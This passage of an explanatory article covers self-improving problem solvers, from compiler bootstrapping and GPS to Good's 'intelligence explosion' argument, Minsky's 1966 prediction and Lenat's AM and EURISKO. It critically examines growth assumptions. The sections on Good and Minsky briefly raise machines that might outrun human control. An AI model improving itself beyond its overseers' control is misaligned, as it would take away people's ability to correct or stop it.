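# Automated problem solvers that improve themselves

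## What it means for a problem solver to improve itself

An automated problem solver is a computer program that takes a stated problem and searches for a solution. Examples include theorem provers, chess programs and coding agents that fix software bugs. How well a solver works depends on its heuristics (rules of thumb that guide the search and are often right, but not guaranteed to be), its representation (the vocabulary and format in which it states problems), the speed of its code and, if it learns, its training data. Somebody has to find these beforehand, which is itself a problem that a solver could in principle work on. A solver improved this way could then look for further improvements.

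Researchers have pursued this idea since about 1960. One attempt, EURISKO (1976 to 1983), looked for its own heuristics. In 2026 the idea is a subject of public debate under the name "recursive self-improvement". According to Der Spiegel (2026), Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, wrote that such systems did not exist yet but might arrive before most institutions were ready for them.

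### A delivery planner and its preliminary problems

Suppose a parcel firm has a program that decides the order in which a van visits its addresses. The program starts from some order and shortens the trip with six heuristics, such as exchanging two stops, reversing a stretch of the route, or moving one stop elsewhere. It applies them in a fixed sequence and stops when none of them shortens the trip further. Planning one day takes 20 minutes. Finding short routes is the program's main task, the kind of problem the firm bought it to solve.

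The 20 minutes depend partly on the order in which the program applies its six heuristics, and there are 720 possible orders. Finding the fastest one is another ordering problem, so the firm can give it to the same program, replacing addresses with heuristics and kilometres of driving with minutes of computing. The firm has then given its solver an improvement task, which is the problem of finding a change that makes the solver better at its main task.

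A self-improving solver needs an evaluator, a test or score that determines whether a change is kept. For the planner, this could be a test that plans a few past days with the candidate sequence, times the run, and checks that the routes have not become longer. The fixed core is whatever the process does not or cannot change. In the planner, that is nearly everything: the six heuristics themselves, the search routine, the computer and the evaluator.

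Improvement also uses computing time that could go to ordinary work. If the evaluator plans three past days for each candidate, testing one candidate takes about an hour, and testing all 720 would take a month. Suppose the firm tests 24 of them in one day and finds a sequence that cuts the daily planning from 20 minutes to 15. After 288 working days, the new sequence will have saved as much time as the search took. Whether a search saves time overall depends heavily on the hit rate, the share of generated candidates that turn out to be useful, and therefore on which candidates the program tries. Choosing those candidates is a preliminary problem to the preliminary problem of finding an improvement, and it could have a preliminary problem of its own.

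### The compiler that compiles itself

A compiler translates programs from a programming language into instructions that a processor executes directly. An optimising compiler also rearranges those instructions so that they run faster. It is a modest problem solver, since it mostly follows set rules and searches little. But a compiler is itself a program, so one written in the language it translates can translate itself. Improving itself is then its main task with its own source code as the input, which makes it the clearest case to start from.

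Let S be the source text of a new optimising compiler, and let C(S) be the program that a compiler C produces from S.

- An older compiler C₀, which produces slow code, translates S. The result, C₁ = C₀(S), follows the new rules and therefore produces fast code. It runs slowly itself, because C₀ produced it.
- C₁ translates S. The result, C₂ = C₁(S), produces fast code and also runs fast.
- C₂ translates S, which gives C₃ = C₂(S). Since C₁ and C₂ carry out the same source text, they differ in speed but give the same output for the same input. C₃ is therefore identical to C₂.

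The loop reaches a fixed point at C₂, so every further round returns C₂ again. The textbook chapter *Bootstrapping a Compiler* gives an example of the slow stage. A "quick-and-dirty" compiler translates the real one, and the result works as intended but probably runs slowly. Using that result to translate the real compiler once more fixes the speed, and further translations bring no improvement. What a compiler produces depends on the rules in its source, and self-compilation changes only how quickly the compiler applies those rules.

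(The argument needs a compiler that does the same work however long it takes. A compiler that searched for better code until a clock ran out would get further in the same minutes once it ran faster, so C₃ might beat C₂. Ordinary compilers mostly don't work that way.)

Programmers at MIT came to self-compilation indirectly. John McCarthy had designed the language LISP there in the late 1950s, and at first an interpreter ran LISP programs, carrying out the source step by step without translating it. According to Blair's *Structure of Lisp Compiler*, Robert Brayton began the first LISP compiler in 1957, with help from David Park, and it was working by 1960. He wrote it in assembly language, a notation that closely follows machine instructions. In the same years Klim Maling wrote a LISP compiler in LISP, which the group apparently dropped on the argument that Brayton's would obviously be faster.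 That argument holds only until the LISP version has compiled itself, because its speed then depends on the quality of the code it generates. Brayton's compiler became hard to maintain after he left.

Timothy Hart and Michael Levin then wrote a new compiler entirely in LISP, around 1961. They debugged it under the interpreter and then had it compile itself. This took more than five minutes on an IBM 7090, because the interpreter was still running most of the compiler for most of that time. Hart and Levin expected a compiled function to run about 40 times as fast as an interpreted one. According to Olsen's *The First Lisp Compiler*, so large a speedup was possible because the interpreter was not especially efficient. They punched out the compiled compiler so that nobody would have to repeat the slow run. If the compiled compiler had compiled its own source again, it would have finished far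 sooner but produced the same instructions, so the large gain in speed could happen only once.

They also called theirs the first compiler ever to compile itself "by being executed interpretively", in a memo that the Computer History Museum's *LISP 1.5 family* dates to about 1962. The qualifier is needed because NELIAC, a US Navy Electronics Laboratory compiler for a dialect of ALGOL, was already bootstrapping itself by 1958. Olsen also mentions RUNCIBLE, for which Donald Knuth wrote a translation algorithm in RUNCIBLE's own language. According to The Shape of Code's *The first compiler was implemented in itself* (2017), Corrado Böhm's doctoral thesis of the early 1950s contained a compiler written in the unnamed language it translated.

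GCC, the GNU project's widely used free compiler, goes through the loop whenever someone builds it in the default way on the machine where it will run. GCC's *Makefile Targets* describes a three-stage build, in which the compiler already on the machine builds GCC (C₁), C₁ builds GCC again (C₂), and C₂ builds it a third time (C₃). The developers use the third build to check that C₂ and C₃ are identical, and they neither expect nor get any extra speed from it. A mismatch normally means that C₂ has translated GCC wrongly, which GCC's installation guide treats as a potentially serious bug.

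This comparison is a strict but narrow evaluator that detects only inconsistency. An error that every generation reproduced exactly would pass, and so would a compiler that produced consistently slow code. OSDev Wiki's *Building GCC* therefore recommends running the compiler's test suite after the comparison.

GCC can also speed itself up through a "profiled" build. A version of the compiler with added counters records which branches of its code run most often during a training run, and a later stage uses the counts to arrange the final compiler better. In experiments with version 3.3, GCC's developers found that this made the compiler about 7 percent faster on C programs. The gain comes from new information, the measurements of the compiler at work, which plain self-compilation doesn't provide. Repeating the process would measure much the same program doing much the same work, so there is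 little reason to expect another 7 percent.

Compilers get better over the years because people improve them. A compiler can benefit from its own optimisations, but a programmer has to find them first. Douglas McIlroy, a colleague of Dennis Ritchie's at Bell Labs, recalled on the mailing list of the Unix Heritage Society, TUHS (2024), that when Ritchie added an optimisation to his C compiler, the source text grew, but the compiled compiler might even shrink because it applied the new optimisation to itself. Another contributor to the thread pointed out that an added optimisation can also speed up compilation, since it leaves less intermediate code for the later phases to process.

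### One tool, a loop, and a loop that gets better at improving

"Self-improvement" covers achievements of very different sizes. The smallest is using a solver once to make a tool. A parcel firm does this when it runs its planner on the sequence of heuristics, keeps the best sequence it finds and doesn't repeat the process. Hart and Levin did the same when they produced their compiler.

In a self-improvement loop, a solver repeatedly works on improving itself, and each round starts from the improved solver. GCC's build has this form, although it gains nothing after the second stage. Ritchie's compiler improved over many rounds, with Ritchie taking part in the loop.

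In recursive self-improvement, each round must also make the solver better at finding further improvements. A solver can get much better at its main task without meeting this condition. For example, the planner with the faster sequence of heuristics finishes its daily work in three quarters of the time, but it would search for the next improvement hardly any faster. Nearly all of that search consists of timing candidates, and the sequence the planner now uses doesn't affect how long a candidate takes to time. A solver can meet the condition if the part that improves also guides the search for improvements. EURISKO's heuristics could in principle do that, since some of them were about finding heuristics.

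The term "recursive self-improvement" is used loosely. Der Spiegel explains it as improvement that proceeds in a loop, which would include many loops that never get better at improving. Alignment Forum's *Recursive self-improvement* distinguishes an agent that makes a linear succession of improvements from one that can also improve its ability to improve, and claims that each step then yields exponentially more than the one before. The distinction is sound, but the prediction does not follow from it. A solver may become 10 percent better at finding improvements in a round that also uses up the easy ones, so that the next is twice as hard to find. Its progress would then slow even though it had improved its ability to improve.

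### Three ways for the gains to run

The solver's gain in round k, as a fraction of its performance at the start of that round, is gₖ. After n rounds, its performance is its initial performance times (1 + g₁)(1 + g₂)…(1 + gₙ). We assume that the first round's gain is 10 percent in every case.

If no further gain follows, performance stays at 1.10 times the starting value. The compiler follows this pattern, though its first step is a different size.

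If the gain halves each round, from 10 percent to 5, then 2.5, and so on, every round still improves the solver, but the compounded gain never exceeds about 21 percent. The first three rounds already produce a gain of about 18 percent. Someone who checked only whether each round succeeded would not notice that the solver had little improvement left.

If each round of self-improvement raises a solver's performance by 10 percent, the gains compound, so performance doubles about every seven rounds and reaches roughly 2.6 times its starting value after ten. This requires each round to produce the same relative improvement as the last, even though earlier rounds have already made the easier improvements.

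| Rounds completed | No gain after the first | Gains halve | Constant 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 1.10 | 1.18 | 1.33 |
| 5 | 1.10 | 1.21 | 1.61 |
| 10 | 1.10 | 1.21 | 2.59 |
| 20 | 1.10 | 1.21 | 6.73 |

The columns agree after one round, so a single successful round is no evidence for any of them over the others. Even two rounds may not be enough to distinguish them. If a solver goes from 50 to 55 correct answers on a test of 100 problems, a second gain of 5 percent would bring it to about 58 and a second gain of 10 percent to about 60 or 61. Chance alone can easily move a score on such a test by five points. Telling a fading loop from a compounding one therefore takes many rounds or a very precise evaluator.

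The table gives the number of rounds but not how long each one takes. Rounds might get shorter as the solver speeds up, or longer as improvements become harder to find. Since 2008, people have argued over growth models meant to determine which effect is stronger.

### What to ask of a self-improving system

"The program modified itself" can mean that the program adopted a new sequence of heuristics, a new heuristic, or a new way of searching for heuristics, and these are very different changes.

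The parts of a solver that stay fixed often limit how far it can improve. The planner can find the best of its 720 sequences, but it will never invent a seventh heuristic, because its improvement task doesn't let it propose one. A large fixed core doesn't always prevent improvement, though. People have improved their tools, notations and schools for thousands of years with brains that have hardly changed.

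The evaluator that judges a change can only select for what it measures. If the parcel firm times its candidates on quiet days in July, it may end up with a sequence that is slow in December, and it would not be able to tell this from the score. If a person steps in where the evaluator falls short, part of the gain is due to that person.

A direct test of whether the gain carries into the next round of improvement would be to give the original solver and the improved one the same improvement task, with the same computing time and evaluator, and compare what each finds. Better results on the main task don't show whether the gain carries over.

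## The first proposals, 1959 to 1970

The parcel firm could give its planner an improvement task only because ordering heuristics happens to resemble ordering addresses. A solver that accepts many kinds of problem doesn't depend on that coincidence. In June 1959, Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw of the RAND Corporation and Herbert Simon of the Carnegie Institute of Technology presented such a solver, the General Problem Solver (GPS), in Paris. Computers and Automation (1959) printed their paper the following month.

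GPS grew out of the Logic Theorist, an earlier program that proved theorems in logic. The Logic Theorist's heuristics came largely from its designers' introspection and were closely tied to logic. In GPS, the designers separated the general methods of search from the facts about a subject. Anyone who wanted to use GPS for trigonometry had to supply the rules of trigonometry, but not a new way of searching.

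### How GPS searched

GPS works on problems that consist of objects and operators that turn one object into another. In chess, the objects are positions and the operators are legal moves. In logic, the objects are formulas and the operators are rules for rewriting them.

The main method of GPS is means-ends analysis. GPS compares the current object with the goal object, picks out a difference, and looks in a "table of connections" for an operator that reduces this kind of difference. If the operator can't yet be applied to the object, making it applicable becomes a subgoal, which GPS handles in the same way. Newell, Shaw and Simon compared this to a father who wants to take his son to nursery school. The difference is distance, which a car reduces, but his car needs a new battery, so he first has to get one from a repair shop.

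For logic, GPS had twelve operators and six kinds of difference. One worked problem is to turn R·(¬P ⊃ Q) into (Q ∨ P)·R, where the dot stands for "and", ∨ for "or", ¬ for "not" and ⊃ for "if … then".

1. R is on the left in the first formula and on the right in the second, which is a difference of position. The table connects position with the rule that swaps the two sides of an "and" or an "or". Applying it gives (¬P ⊃ Q)·R.
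2. The part in brackets has ⊃ where the goal has ∨, a difference of connective. The first rule in the table for this difference accepts only formulas with ∨, so GPS would have to remove a connective difference in order to use it. That is no easier than the original task, and GPS rejects it. The next rule rewrites "if A then B" as "not A, or B" and gives (P ∨ Q)·R, since two negations cancel.
3. P and Q are in the wrong order, so GPS swaps them and reaches (Q ∨ P)·R.

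The full solution has 16 goals and subgoals. GPS proves that (tan x + cot x) sin x cos x = 1 with the same methods but different rules, using 33 goals and subgoals.

People had supplied the list of differences and the table for both subjects. They had also ranked the differences by difficulty, because GPS deals with the hard ones first, and changed the ranking for trigonometry. GPS's performance depended heavily on these choices, and its users had little guidance in making them. Finding a better list, table or ranking was therefore an obvious improvement task.

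Newell, Shaw and Simon wanted GPS to take over this work. They wrote in Computers and Automation that they expected most of its heuristics would eventually be used to find other heuristics, each suited to a single subject. For trigonometry, GPS should learn to rewrite all the functions as sines and cosines. It did roughly this in the worked example, but cumbersomely.

### Finding the table and the differences

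The table is the easier part. It has 72 cells, for twelve rules and six differences, and a program can fill in all of them without search by comparing the two sides of each rule. For example, the swapping rule turns A ∨ B into B ∨ A. If GPS compares these two sides as it would any two formulas, it finds a difference of position, so the rule belongs in the row for position.

This works only after someone has chosen which differences to look for. Newell and Simon (1959), in *A Variety of Intelligent Learning in a General Problem Solver*, proposed having GPS find a good set of differences itself, by treating that task as another problem to solve. This new problem needs its own objects, operators and differences. The following small version, made up for illustration, uses three rules of logic: one swaps two sides, one moves brackets, and one changes the connective.

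| | Main task | Improvement task |
|---|---|---|
| Object | a formula | a set of differences |
| Operator | a rule of logic | split one difference into two |
| Difference to reduce | wrong order, brackets or connective | a difference that points to several rules |
| Goal | the desired formula | a set in which each difference points to one rule |

Suppose GPS starts with a single crude difference, "the two formulas are not the same". All three rules can change that difference, so the table doesn't narrow the choice, and a problem that takes three steps has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible sequences of rules. On the improvement task, because several rules apply to this difference, GPS splits it into "the letters are in a different order" and "something else is different". Only the swapping rule applies to the first, but two rules still apply to the second, so GPS splits that one into a difference in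 connectives and a difference in brackets. Each difference now has exactly one rule, and GPS has one sequence to try instead of 27.

The gain is real, but people still did much of the work. They had to tell GPS that it could split differences by letter order, connectives and brackets. Without letter order, GPS could not have found the difference of position. People also chose the standard for a good set of differences. The fixed core is now smaller at the level of logic, but the improvement task adds a fixed core of its own.

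Not all of this was running in 1959. In the Paris paper's worked solutions, people supplied the differences and connections. Its authors gave the swapping rule as an example of how GPS might infer the table, and thought a program for this would not be difficult to write. They called inferring the table a narrow piece of learning and a start. Having GPS search for the differences as well was a more ambitious proposal, and the paper contains no example of it. A later version of GPS ran on the logic problem above, again with a table of connections included in its data.

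Newell, Shaw and Simon pointed out that writing a program can also be described in terms of objects and operators. The objects are the possible contents of the computer's memory, and the operators are the machine's instructions. In principle, then, GPS could be given a still larger improvement task, writing a better GPS. But this did not mean it could succeed, because the amount of searching generally grows exponentially with the number of steps. There are about 10¹⁴⁸ possible programs of 100 instructions if each instruction is one of 30 kinds, and GPS was much longer than that.

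### Programs that prepared GPS for its problems

GPS can loop even when each difference in its set points to only one operator. Suppose the problem is to get a barefoot person into socks and shoes. The two differences, "no socks" and "no shoes", each have their own operator. If GPS ranks shoes first, it puts them on but then has to take them off to put on the socks, which brings back the difference it had removed. This doesn't happen if it ranks socks first.

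A ranking is therefore promising if the operators for the lower-ranked differences never bring back a higher-ranked one. A program can check this from the table without solving any problems, so this evaluator takes much less work than the parcel firm's test runs. The ranking for logic had eight entries, because GPS counted missing and surplus symbols separately. Eight entries can be ordered in 40,320 ways, more than anyone would want to test on real problems.

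Eavarone's *A Program That Generates Good Difference Orderings for GPS* (1969) describes a program for this part of the work, written at Case Western Reserve University. MIT CSAIL's bibliography *George W. Ernst* lists two related papers, Ernst's "Sufficient conditions for the success of GPS" (1969) and "Mechanical discovery of classes of problem-solving strategies" (1982), which he published with Michael Goldstein. This work moved from stating when GPS succeeds to having a machine look for the strategies.

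These were tools for GPS. A better ranking helps GPS with its logic problems, but it doesn't help the program that generates rankings, unless GPS does the generating itself. So this research automated a part of the improvement task without closing the loop. (Newell came back to solvers that treat their own difficulties as problems in the 1980s, with a program called Soar.)

### Good's ultraintelligent machine

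While GPS's designers looked for ways to fill in a table, the British mathematician Irving John Good asked what would follow if a machine could do all such work better than people. Good had been a statistician in Alan Turing's wartime codebreaking team. He gave talks on the question in October 1962 and January 1963 and finished a first draft in April 1963, according to the footnote reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) presents the argument in a few sentences. Its steps are numbered below.

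1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass any person, however clever, in all intellectual activities.
2. Designing machines is one of these activities.
3. Therefore, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. Therefore, the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

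Premises 1 and 2 establish that the machine would be a better designer than any person. They don't quite establish that it would be better than the large group of people who built it, since Good compared it with individuals. They also don't establish step 3, if "even better" means better than the machine itself. A better designer than the people who built the first machine could presumably build one at least as good. It might well build a better one, but that depends on how hard it is to improve on the first machine, which the definition doesn't cover.

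Step 4 requires even more, because every later machine must also be able to design a better one. Let q be a designer's skill at designing machines, and let f(q) be the skill of the best machine the designer can build. Suppose people have a skill of 100 and build a machine with a skill of 150.

- If f(q) = 1.5q, the machines that follow have skills of 225, about 338 and about 506, and the growth never stops. This is what Good had in mind.
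- If f(q) = 100 + q/2, they have skills of 175, 187.5 and 193.75. Every machine designs a better one, just as step 3 requires, yet none of them ever reaches 200.

The first machine alone would not show which case holds, just as a single successful round of self-improvement would not. Good's "unquestionably" therefore depends on an assumption about f that he did not defend in that argument. Others have since tried to test the assumption, mostly with growth models.

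Good's own paper also gives a reason to doubt that design skill is the only thing that matters. Good thought that designing an ultraintelligent machine required a better understanding of the human brain, human thought, or both, and he offered a theory of how groups of brain cells store meaning and memories. If later machines also depended on such findings, a brilliant designer might have to wait for slow experiments.

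None of this made him want to delay. Good held that the survival of humanity depended on building such a machine early.

### Minsky's two requirements

Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research at MIT, described two requirements for a self-improving program in a passage from September 1966, reprinted in Scientific American's *A Veiled Warning on Artificial Intelligence from 1966*. The program needs at least a rudimentary understanding of its own problem-solving process, and some ability to recognise an improvement when it finds one, which means it needs an evaluator. With a model of its own workings, it could then apply its problem-solving power to itself. Minsky saw no inherent reason why a machine could not do this.

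Minsky thought that existing programs were "not quite smart enough", because they could improve only programs much simpler than themselves. He presumably meant improvements to a program's way of solving problems, since Hart and Levin's LISP compiler had greatly sped itself up a few years earlier. The compiler did this by applying fixed rules and found no new ones.

He also predicted that once people had devised programs with a genuine capacity for self-improvement, "a rapid evolutionary process will begin". He left open whether people could keep control of the resulting machines.

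According to the prediction, a program needs to gain this capacity only once. But if a program becomes more complicated as it improves, each version is harder to understand than the last, and a program that could just manage to improve its first version might be unable to improve its fifth. For the process to continue, the program's ability to improve programs has to keep pace with its own complexity. Good's argument also left out a version of this assumption.

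### What GPS could not have carried over

Good's argument is about a machine that is an excellent designer by definition. He doesn't explain how a solver that is good at something else would become an excellent designer. For a solver like GPS to start an intelligence explosion, getting better at its main task would have to make it better at designing solvers, and the same would have to be true of each solver it designed.

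The work on GPS gives little reason to expect that. In the miniature example, GPS ends up with separate differences for letter order, connectives and brackets, which are useful for rewriting formulas. When it next looks for a set of differences, say for trigonometry, it compares sets of differences, which have no connectives or brackets, so the differences it found for logic don't help. GPS could also look for better differences for the task of finding differences, but that is a third problem, and somebody would have to supply the features and the standard for it too.

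All these levels share the general part of GPS, which consists of means-ends analysis, the planning method, and the procedure for rejecting goals not worth pursuing. Improving that part would help with both logic and the search for differences. But people had written it, and finding better tables and differences would not have changed it.

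## AM, a program that looked for mathematical concepts, 1976

GPS needed somebody to set it a problem. Douglas Lenat, a doctoral student at Stanford who had GPS's co-designer Allen Newell on his thesis committee, wrote a program that chose its own topics. It started from elementary ideas about sets, defined further mathematical concepts, looked for examples of them and conjectured how they were related. Lenat (1976), in *AM*, describes how the program got from sets to prime numbers. ("AM" once stood for something, but Lenat dropped the meaning.)

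AM could use each concept it found to find others. Once it had multiplication, it could look for divisors, and once it had divisors, it could look for primes. Its main task was therefore partly an improvement task, because each discovery gave it more concepts to use in its search. Its heuristics were part of the fixed core, which AM could not change.

### Concepts, tasks and heuristics

AM stored each concept as a frame, a record with a fixed list of slots. The 25 kinds of slot included definitions, examples, generalisations, conjectures and "worth", a number for how valuable the concept seemed. *Designing a Rule System That Searches for Scientific Discoveries* (Lenat and Harris, 1977) reproduces the frame for prime numbers as it looked after AM had explored them. It has three equivalent definitions, examples from 2 to 17, the near misses 0 and 1, and a worth of 800. Lenat supplied 115 concepts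 at the start, including set, union and equality but not numbers or proof, and left most of their slots blank.

A typical task was to fill in one slot of one concept. AM started with about 2,000 blank slots, far too many to try in turn, so it kept an agenda, a list of tasks ordered by rating. A task got onto the agenda only if a heuristic proposed it and attached a reason with a number. If another heuristic proposed the same task for a new reason, the rating rose, but repeating an old reason made no difference. Tasks related to the one AM had just finished got a bonus. AM took the task at the top, worked on it, and went back to the agenda. The rating also determined how much computing time a task got, so a task rated 350 might get 35 seconds.

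Lenat gave AM about 250 heuristics, each with a condition and an action. The action could fill a slot, create a concept or put a new task on the agenda. He attached each heuristic to the most general concept it suited, and more specific concepts inherited it. To invert a permutation, for instance, AM looked for methods under permutations, then under bijections, then under functions in general. It tried the specific methods first because the general ones tended to be weaker. Lenat wrote in *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* (1977) that he got most of the heuristics by introspection, as the designers of the Logic Theorist had.

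### Changing a definition

AM's definitions were LISP predicates, short programs that answer true or false when given an object. AM could make a new concept by changing such a program or combining it with another. Here is a simplified example, made up for illustration, in which a set is a list without repeated elements. This predicate defines a set of sets:

```
(LAMBDA (X)
  (AND (IS-SET X)
       (EVERY X (FUNCTION IS-SET))))
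```

It tests whether X is a set and whether every element of X is one too. Replacing the first IS-SET by IS-LIST gives:

```
(LAMBDA (X)
  (AND (IS-LIST X)
       (EVERY X (FUNCTION IS-SET))))
```

This defines a list of sets. Everything that passed the old test passes the new one, and so does a list that contains the same set twice. The new concept is more general and makes sense, although the change only swapped one word of code. A high proportion of such changes in AM produced meaningful concepts. Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) attributes this to a deep relationship between LISP and mathematics.

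### From equality to numbers

The thesis chapter *Results* (1976) lists the tasks from a single run of AM, which Lenat thought was perhaps the best one overall. He left out some of the duller tasks, so the list makes the run look somewhat more productive than it was.

Early in the run, AM tried to find examples of equality, partly by testing random pairs of known objects, which are rarely equal. When a concept had very few examples, a heuristic proposed generalising it, because a slightly less restrictive concept might be more interesting.

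Two lists are equal if their first elements are equal and their remainders are equal. Without the condition on first elements, the test only checks whether the lists have the same length, and without the condition on remainders, it compares only the first elements. AM came up with both concepts, "Same-size" and "Equal-CARs" (CAR is LISP's name for the first element), along with some useless ones.

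AM then applied an operation called Canonize to Same-size and Equal. Canonize looks for a way to put objects into a standard form, so that two objects have the same size exactly when their standard forms are equal. AM found one that amounts to replacing every element with the symbol T, so the lists (a b c) and (x y z) both become (T T T). These standard forms were bags, collections in which repetition counts but order doesn't. Lenat renamed the concept of these bags "Numbers", with (T T T) as 3.

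AM arrived at arithmetic by restricting its operations on bags to bags of Ts. Uniting (T T) with (T T T) gives (T T T T T), which is addition. Taking one bag away from another is subtraction, except that taking a larger number from a smaller one leaves zero. Sets would not have worked, because a set ignores repetition, so {T, T, T} is the same set as {T}.

Much of the step from Same-size to numbers, which looks like the biggest in the run, was already in Canonize, one of the 115 concepts Lenat gave AM at the start. He also supplied the bags and the operation of restricting. AM itself arrived at Same-size and combined these pieces.

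### From multiplication to Goldbach's conjecture

The same run continued into the theory of divisibility. Other operations came in between, but the main line was as follows.

1. **Multiplication.** Another of Lenat's starting concepts, Parallel-join2, builds new operations out of old ones. While looking for examples of it, AM produced an operation that replaces each element of one bag with a copy of a second bag and joins the copies. From (T T T) and (T T) it makes a bag of six Ts. Lenat renamed it "TIMES". AM later constructed the same operation in two other ways, one of them by repeated addition, and found that they matched.

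2. **Factorisation.** One heuristic sent AM from any interesting relation to its inverse. The inverse of multiplication takes a number to all the bags of numbers greater than 1 that have it as their product. For 12, these are (12), (2 6), (3 4) and (2 2 3). AM computed them inefficiently, so it asked for a better algorithm and got one from its user, presumably Lenat.

3. **Divisors.** AM composed this inverse with a general form of union, which collects the numbers in the bags and so gives, in effect, the divisors of a number. The name and a faster algorithm again came from the user.

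4. **Primes.** Another heuristic applies when a relation leads from A to B. It directs attention to those members of A that lead to extreme members of B, which here meant numbers with very few divisors. In a trace that Lenat and Harris print, AM found no number without divisors, one number with a single divisor, 24 with two and 11 with three. All those with three were squares, and their square roots all had exactly two divisors. This unexpected connection raised the ratings of both concepts. The numbers with two divisors are the primes.

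5. **Unique factorisation.** The bags for each number always included one made up of primes. When AM kept only such bags, there was always exactly one, such as (2 2 3) for 12. Lenat renamed this conjecture "the unique factorization theorem".

6. **Goldbach's conjecture.** AM had noticed an analogy between addition and multiplication, and it inverted addition as well. That produced hordes of boring conjectures, so it narrowed the inverse to primes, even numbers, squares and so on. For even numbers, the bags always included one made up of primes. Lenat called this "Goldbach's conjecture", after the famous proposition that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes.

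The last of these names, Goldbach's conjecture, may credit AM with too much. Goldbach's conjecture requires exactly two primes in each bag, but the chapter's definition allows bags of any size. That would make AM's conjecture trivial, because every even number is a sum of 2s. However, a footnote to a later step refers to sums of two primes, so AM may have been working with pairs all along.

AM found the primes with the heuristic about extreme members, but this is weaker evidence than if Lenat had written the heuristic without primes in mind. In his thesis, he introduces it by working backwards from primes and asking how somebody might have been led to define them. He suggests this kind of analysis as a way to collect heuristics in general. A heuristic that comes from a known discovery can still be useful elsewhere, and this one also led AM to numbers with unusually many divisors.

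People chose most of the names for AM's concepts. Lenat (1983) mentions in *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* that large blocks of AM's code dealt with choosing names, but most of the names it produced were uninspired combinations of old ones, like "Self-Times" for squaring. A name like "2-Div" makes a concept look less impressive in a list of results, though it doesn't change what the definition computes.

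AM could not prove anything and judged its conjectures by examples. In the listed run, it concluded that if a product is a square, the numbers multiplied must be squares too. That is false, since 2 × 8 = 16, though the mistake apparently did no harm. Lenat reported that AM found no mathematics new to mankind purely on its own.

### How the run ended

Lenat and Harris report that in a run using one hour of computing time on a PDP-10, a mainframe of the period, AM carried out 200 tasks, averaging 18 seconds each. For a typical task, it found about 35 heuristics that might be relevant, and about a dozen of them fired.

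AM ended with about three times as many concepts as it started with, so it had added roughly 230. Half of these were "losers" by both Lenat's judgement and AM's own ratings, and half of the rest were of only marginal interest. That leaves between 55 and 60 good ones, or about a quarter, which is a respectable rate for a program that makes its candidates by altering and combining definitions. That count is hard to reconcile with the claim in *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* that AM rediscovered "hundreds of common concepts" and theorems in an hour, unless many of the hundreds were theorems.

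AM then found good concepts more slowly. It defined each new concept in terms of earlier ones, so the chains of definitions grew longer. Prime pairs, for example, depended on primes and addition, primes on divisors, divisors on multiplication, multiplication on addition, and addition on the union of bags. Lenat had written heuristics only for the concepts at the bottom of this chain, so AM had to use heuristics about unions to guide its work on prime pairs.

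One of these heuristics rated a union as interesting if it had properties that neither of its parts had. AM had defined prime pairs using sums p + q = r in which all three numbers are prime, and the heuristic led it to look for an r with properties that p and q lacked. The search found nothing useful. Two odd primes add to an even number greater than 2, which can't be prime, so either p or q has to be 2. Someone who knew this would have seen at once that r is just the other prime plus 2. The heuristic was still valid for sums of primes, but it was too general to help with them.

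Lenat and Harris write that AM began to "thrash" and worked on unpromising concepts such as prime triples. (If these are three primes in steps of two, the only example is 3, 5 and 7, because one of any three numbers spaced this way is divisible by 3.) The task list in *Results* has a similar stretch near its end. AM composed the composition operation with itself, which produced monstrous combinations, very few of them useful, and then spent about 20 more tasks on the useless ones.

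The growing number of concepts made this worse. Each new concept with its own frame added a couple of dozen blank slots, so tripling the number of concepts could roughly triple the number of possible tasks. AM then had to use the same 250 heuristics to choose among far more tasks, and the heuristics offered less guidance on most of them.

AM's evaluator limited it, as did its lack of better heuristics. Its existing heuristics could have led it to remainders, greatest common divisors and the relation "greater than", but it never reached them. The tasks on the way there never got high enough ratings, so the available time went to other tasks.

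In another experiment, Lenat added a couple of dozen concepts from plane geometry, and AM was almost as productive there as it had been with sets, so its heuristics were useful outside set theory too. They probably worked best on concepts close to those AM had been given, and here a person had given it new ones. AM couldn't create new heuristics itself. For example, it could define primes, but it had no way to turn what it found about them into a rule for studying them.

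That was partly Lenat's decision, made to get the program finished. He built AM on the assumption that its set of heuristics would not need to grow, which he listed among the "convenient falsehoods" that had let one person build AM in a year. The format of the heuristics was another obstacle, because Lenat had put so few constraints on how they were written that AM could hardly analyse or modify them, whereas it could read and alter the definitions of its concepts.

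Lenat and Harris concluded that AM's main deficiency was a lack of heuristics for creating and changing heuristics. In a note with the draft of their paper, dated April 1977, Lenat said he was already finalising the design of a successor. AM explored sets and numbers, so the obvious plan was to make heuristics another field in which it could look for examples, form generalisations and define new concepts. This turned out to be much harder than Lenat had expected. He recalled in 1983 that it had seemed straightforward at first.

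## EURISKO, a program that looked for its own heuristics, 1976 to 1983

Lenat first applied AM's heuristics to each other, and the results were repeatedly terrible. Each heuristic consisted mainly of two pieces of LISP code, one for the condition and one for the action, and many of these pieces were more than a page long. The small changes that had worked on AM's short definitions usually made such long heuristics useless.

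He spent much of the next six years working on a format in which small changes to a rule would make sense. The result was EURISKO, a program that ran mostly on Xerox 1100s, which were early personal computers for LISP.

### Rules made of small parts

In EURISKO, every heuristic is a concept with its own frame, as union and prime numbers were in AM. A rule about when to generalise a concept can therefore apply to another rule, or to itself. *Heuristic Search for New Microcircuit Structures* (Lenat, Sutherland and Gibbons, 1982) describes a rule to look for more specialised versions of anything that is sometimes useful but sometimes just takes up a lot of time. The rule itself fitted this description, so EURISKO looked for more specialised versions of it. One of the useful results was a rule to look for extremely specialised versions of anything that *usually* just takes up time.

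The condition and action of a rule are spread over many slots. This is part of the frame of H65, a rule that Lenat wrote for simulating electronic devices:

| Slot | Contents |
|---|---|
| IfSimulating | a physical device |
| IfPotentiallyRelevant | code that picks out the device's solid materials |
| IfTrulyRelevant | a test for more than one kind of material |
| ThenCompute | code that works out how far charges drift into neighbouring regions |
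| ThenAnalyze | code that works out what happens at each boundary |
| Worth | 750 |
| Overall record | 12 successes, averaging 89 seconds |

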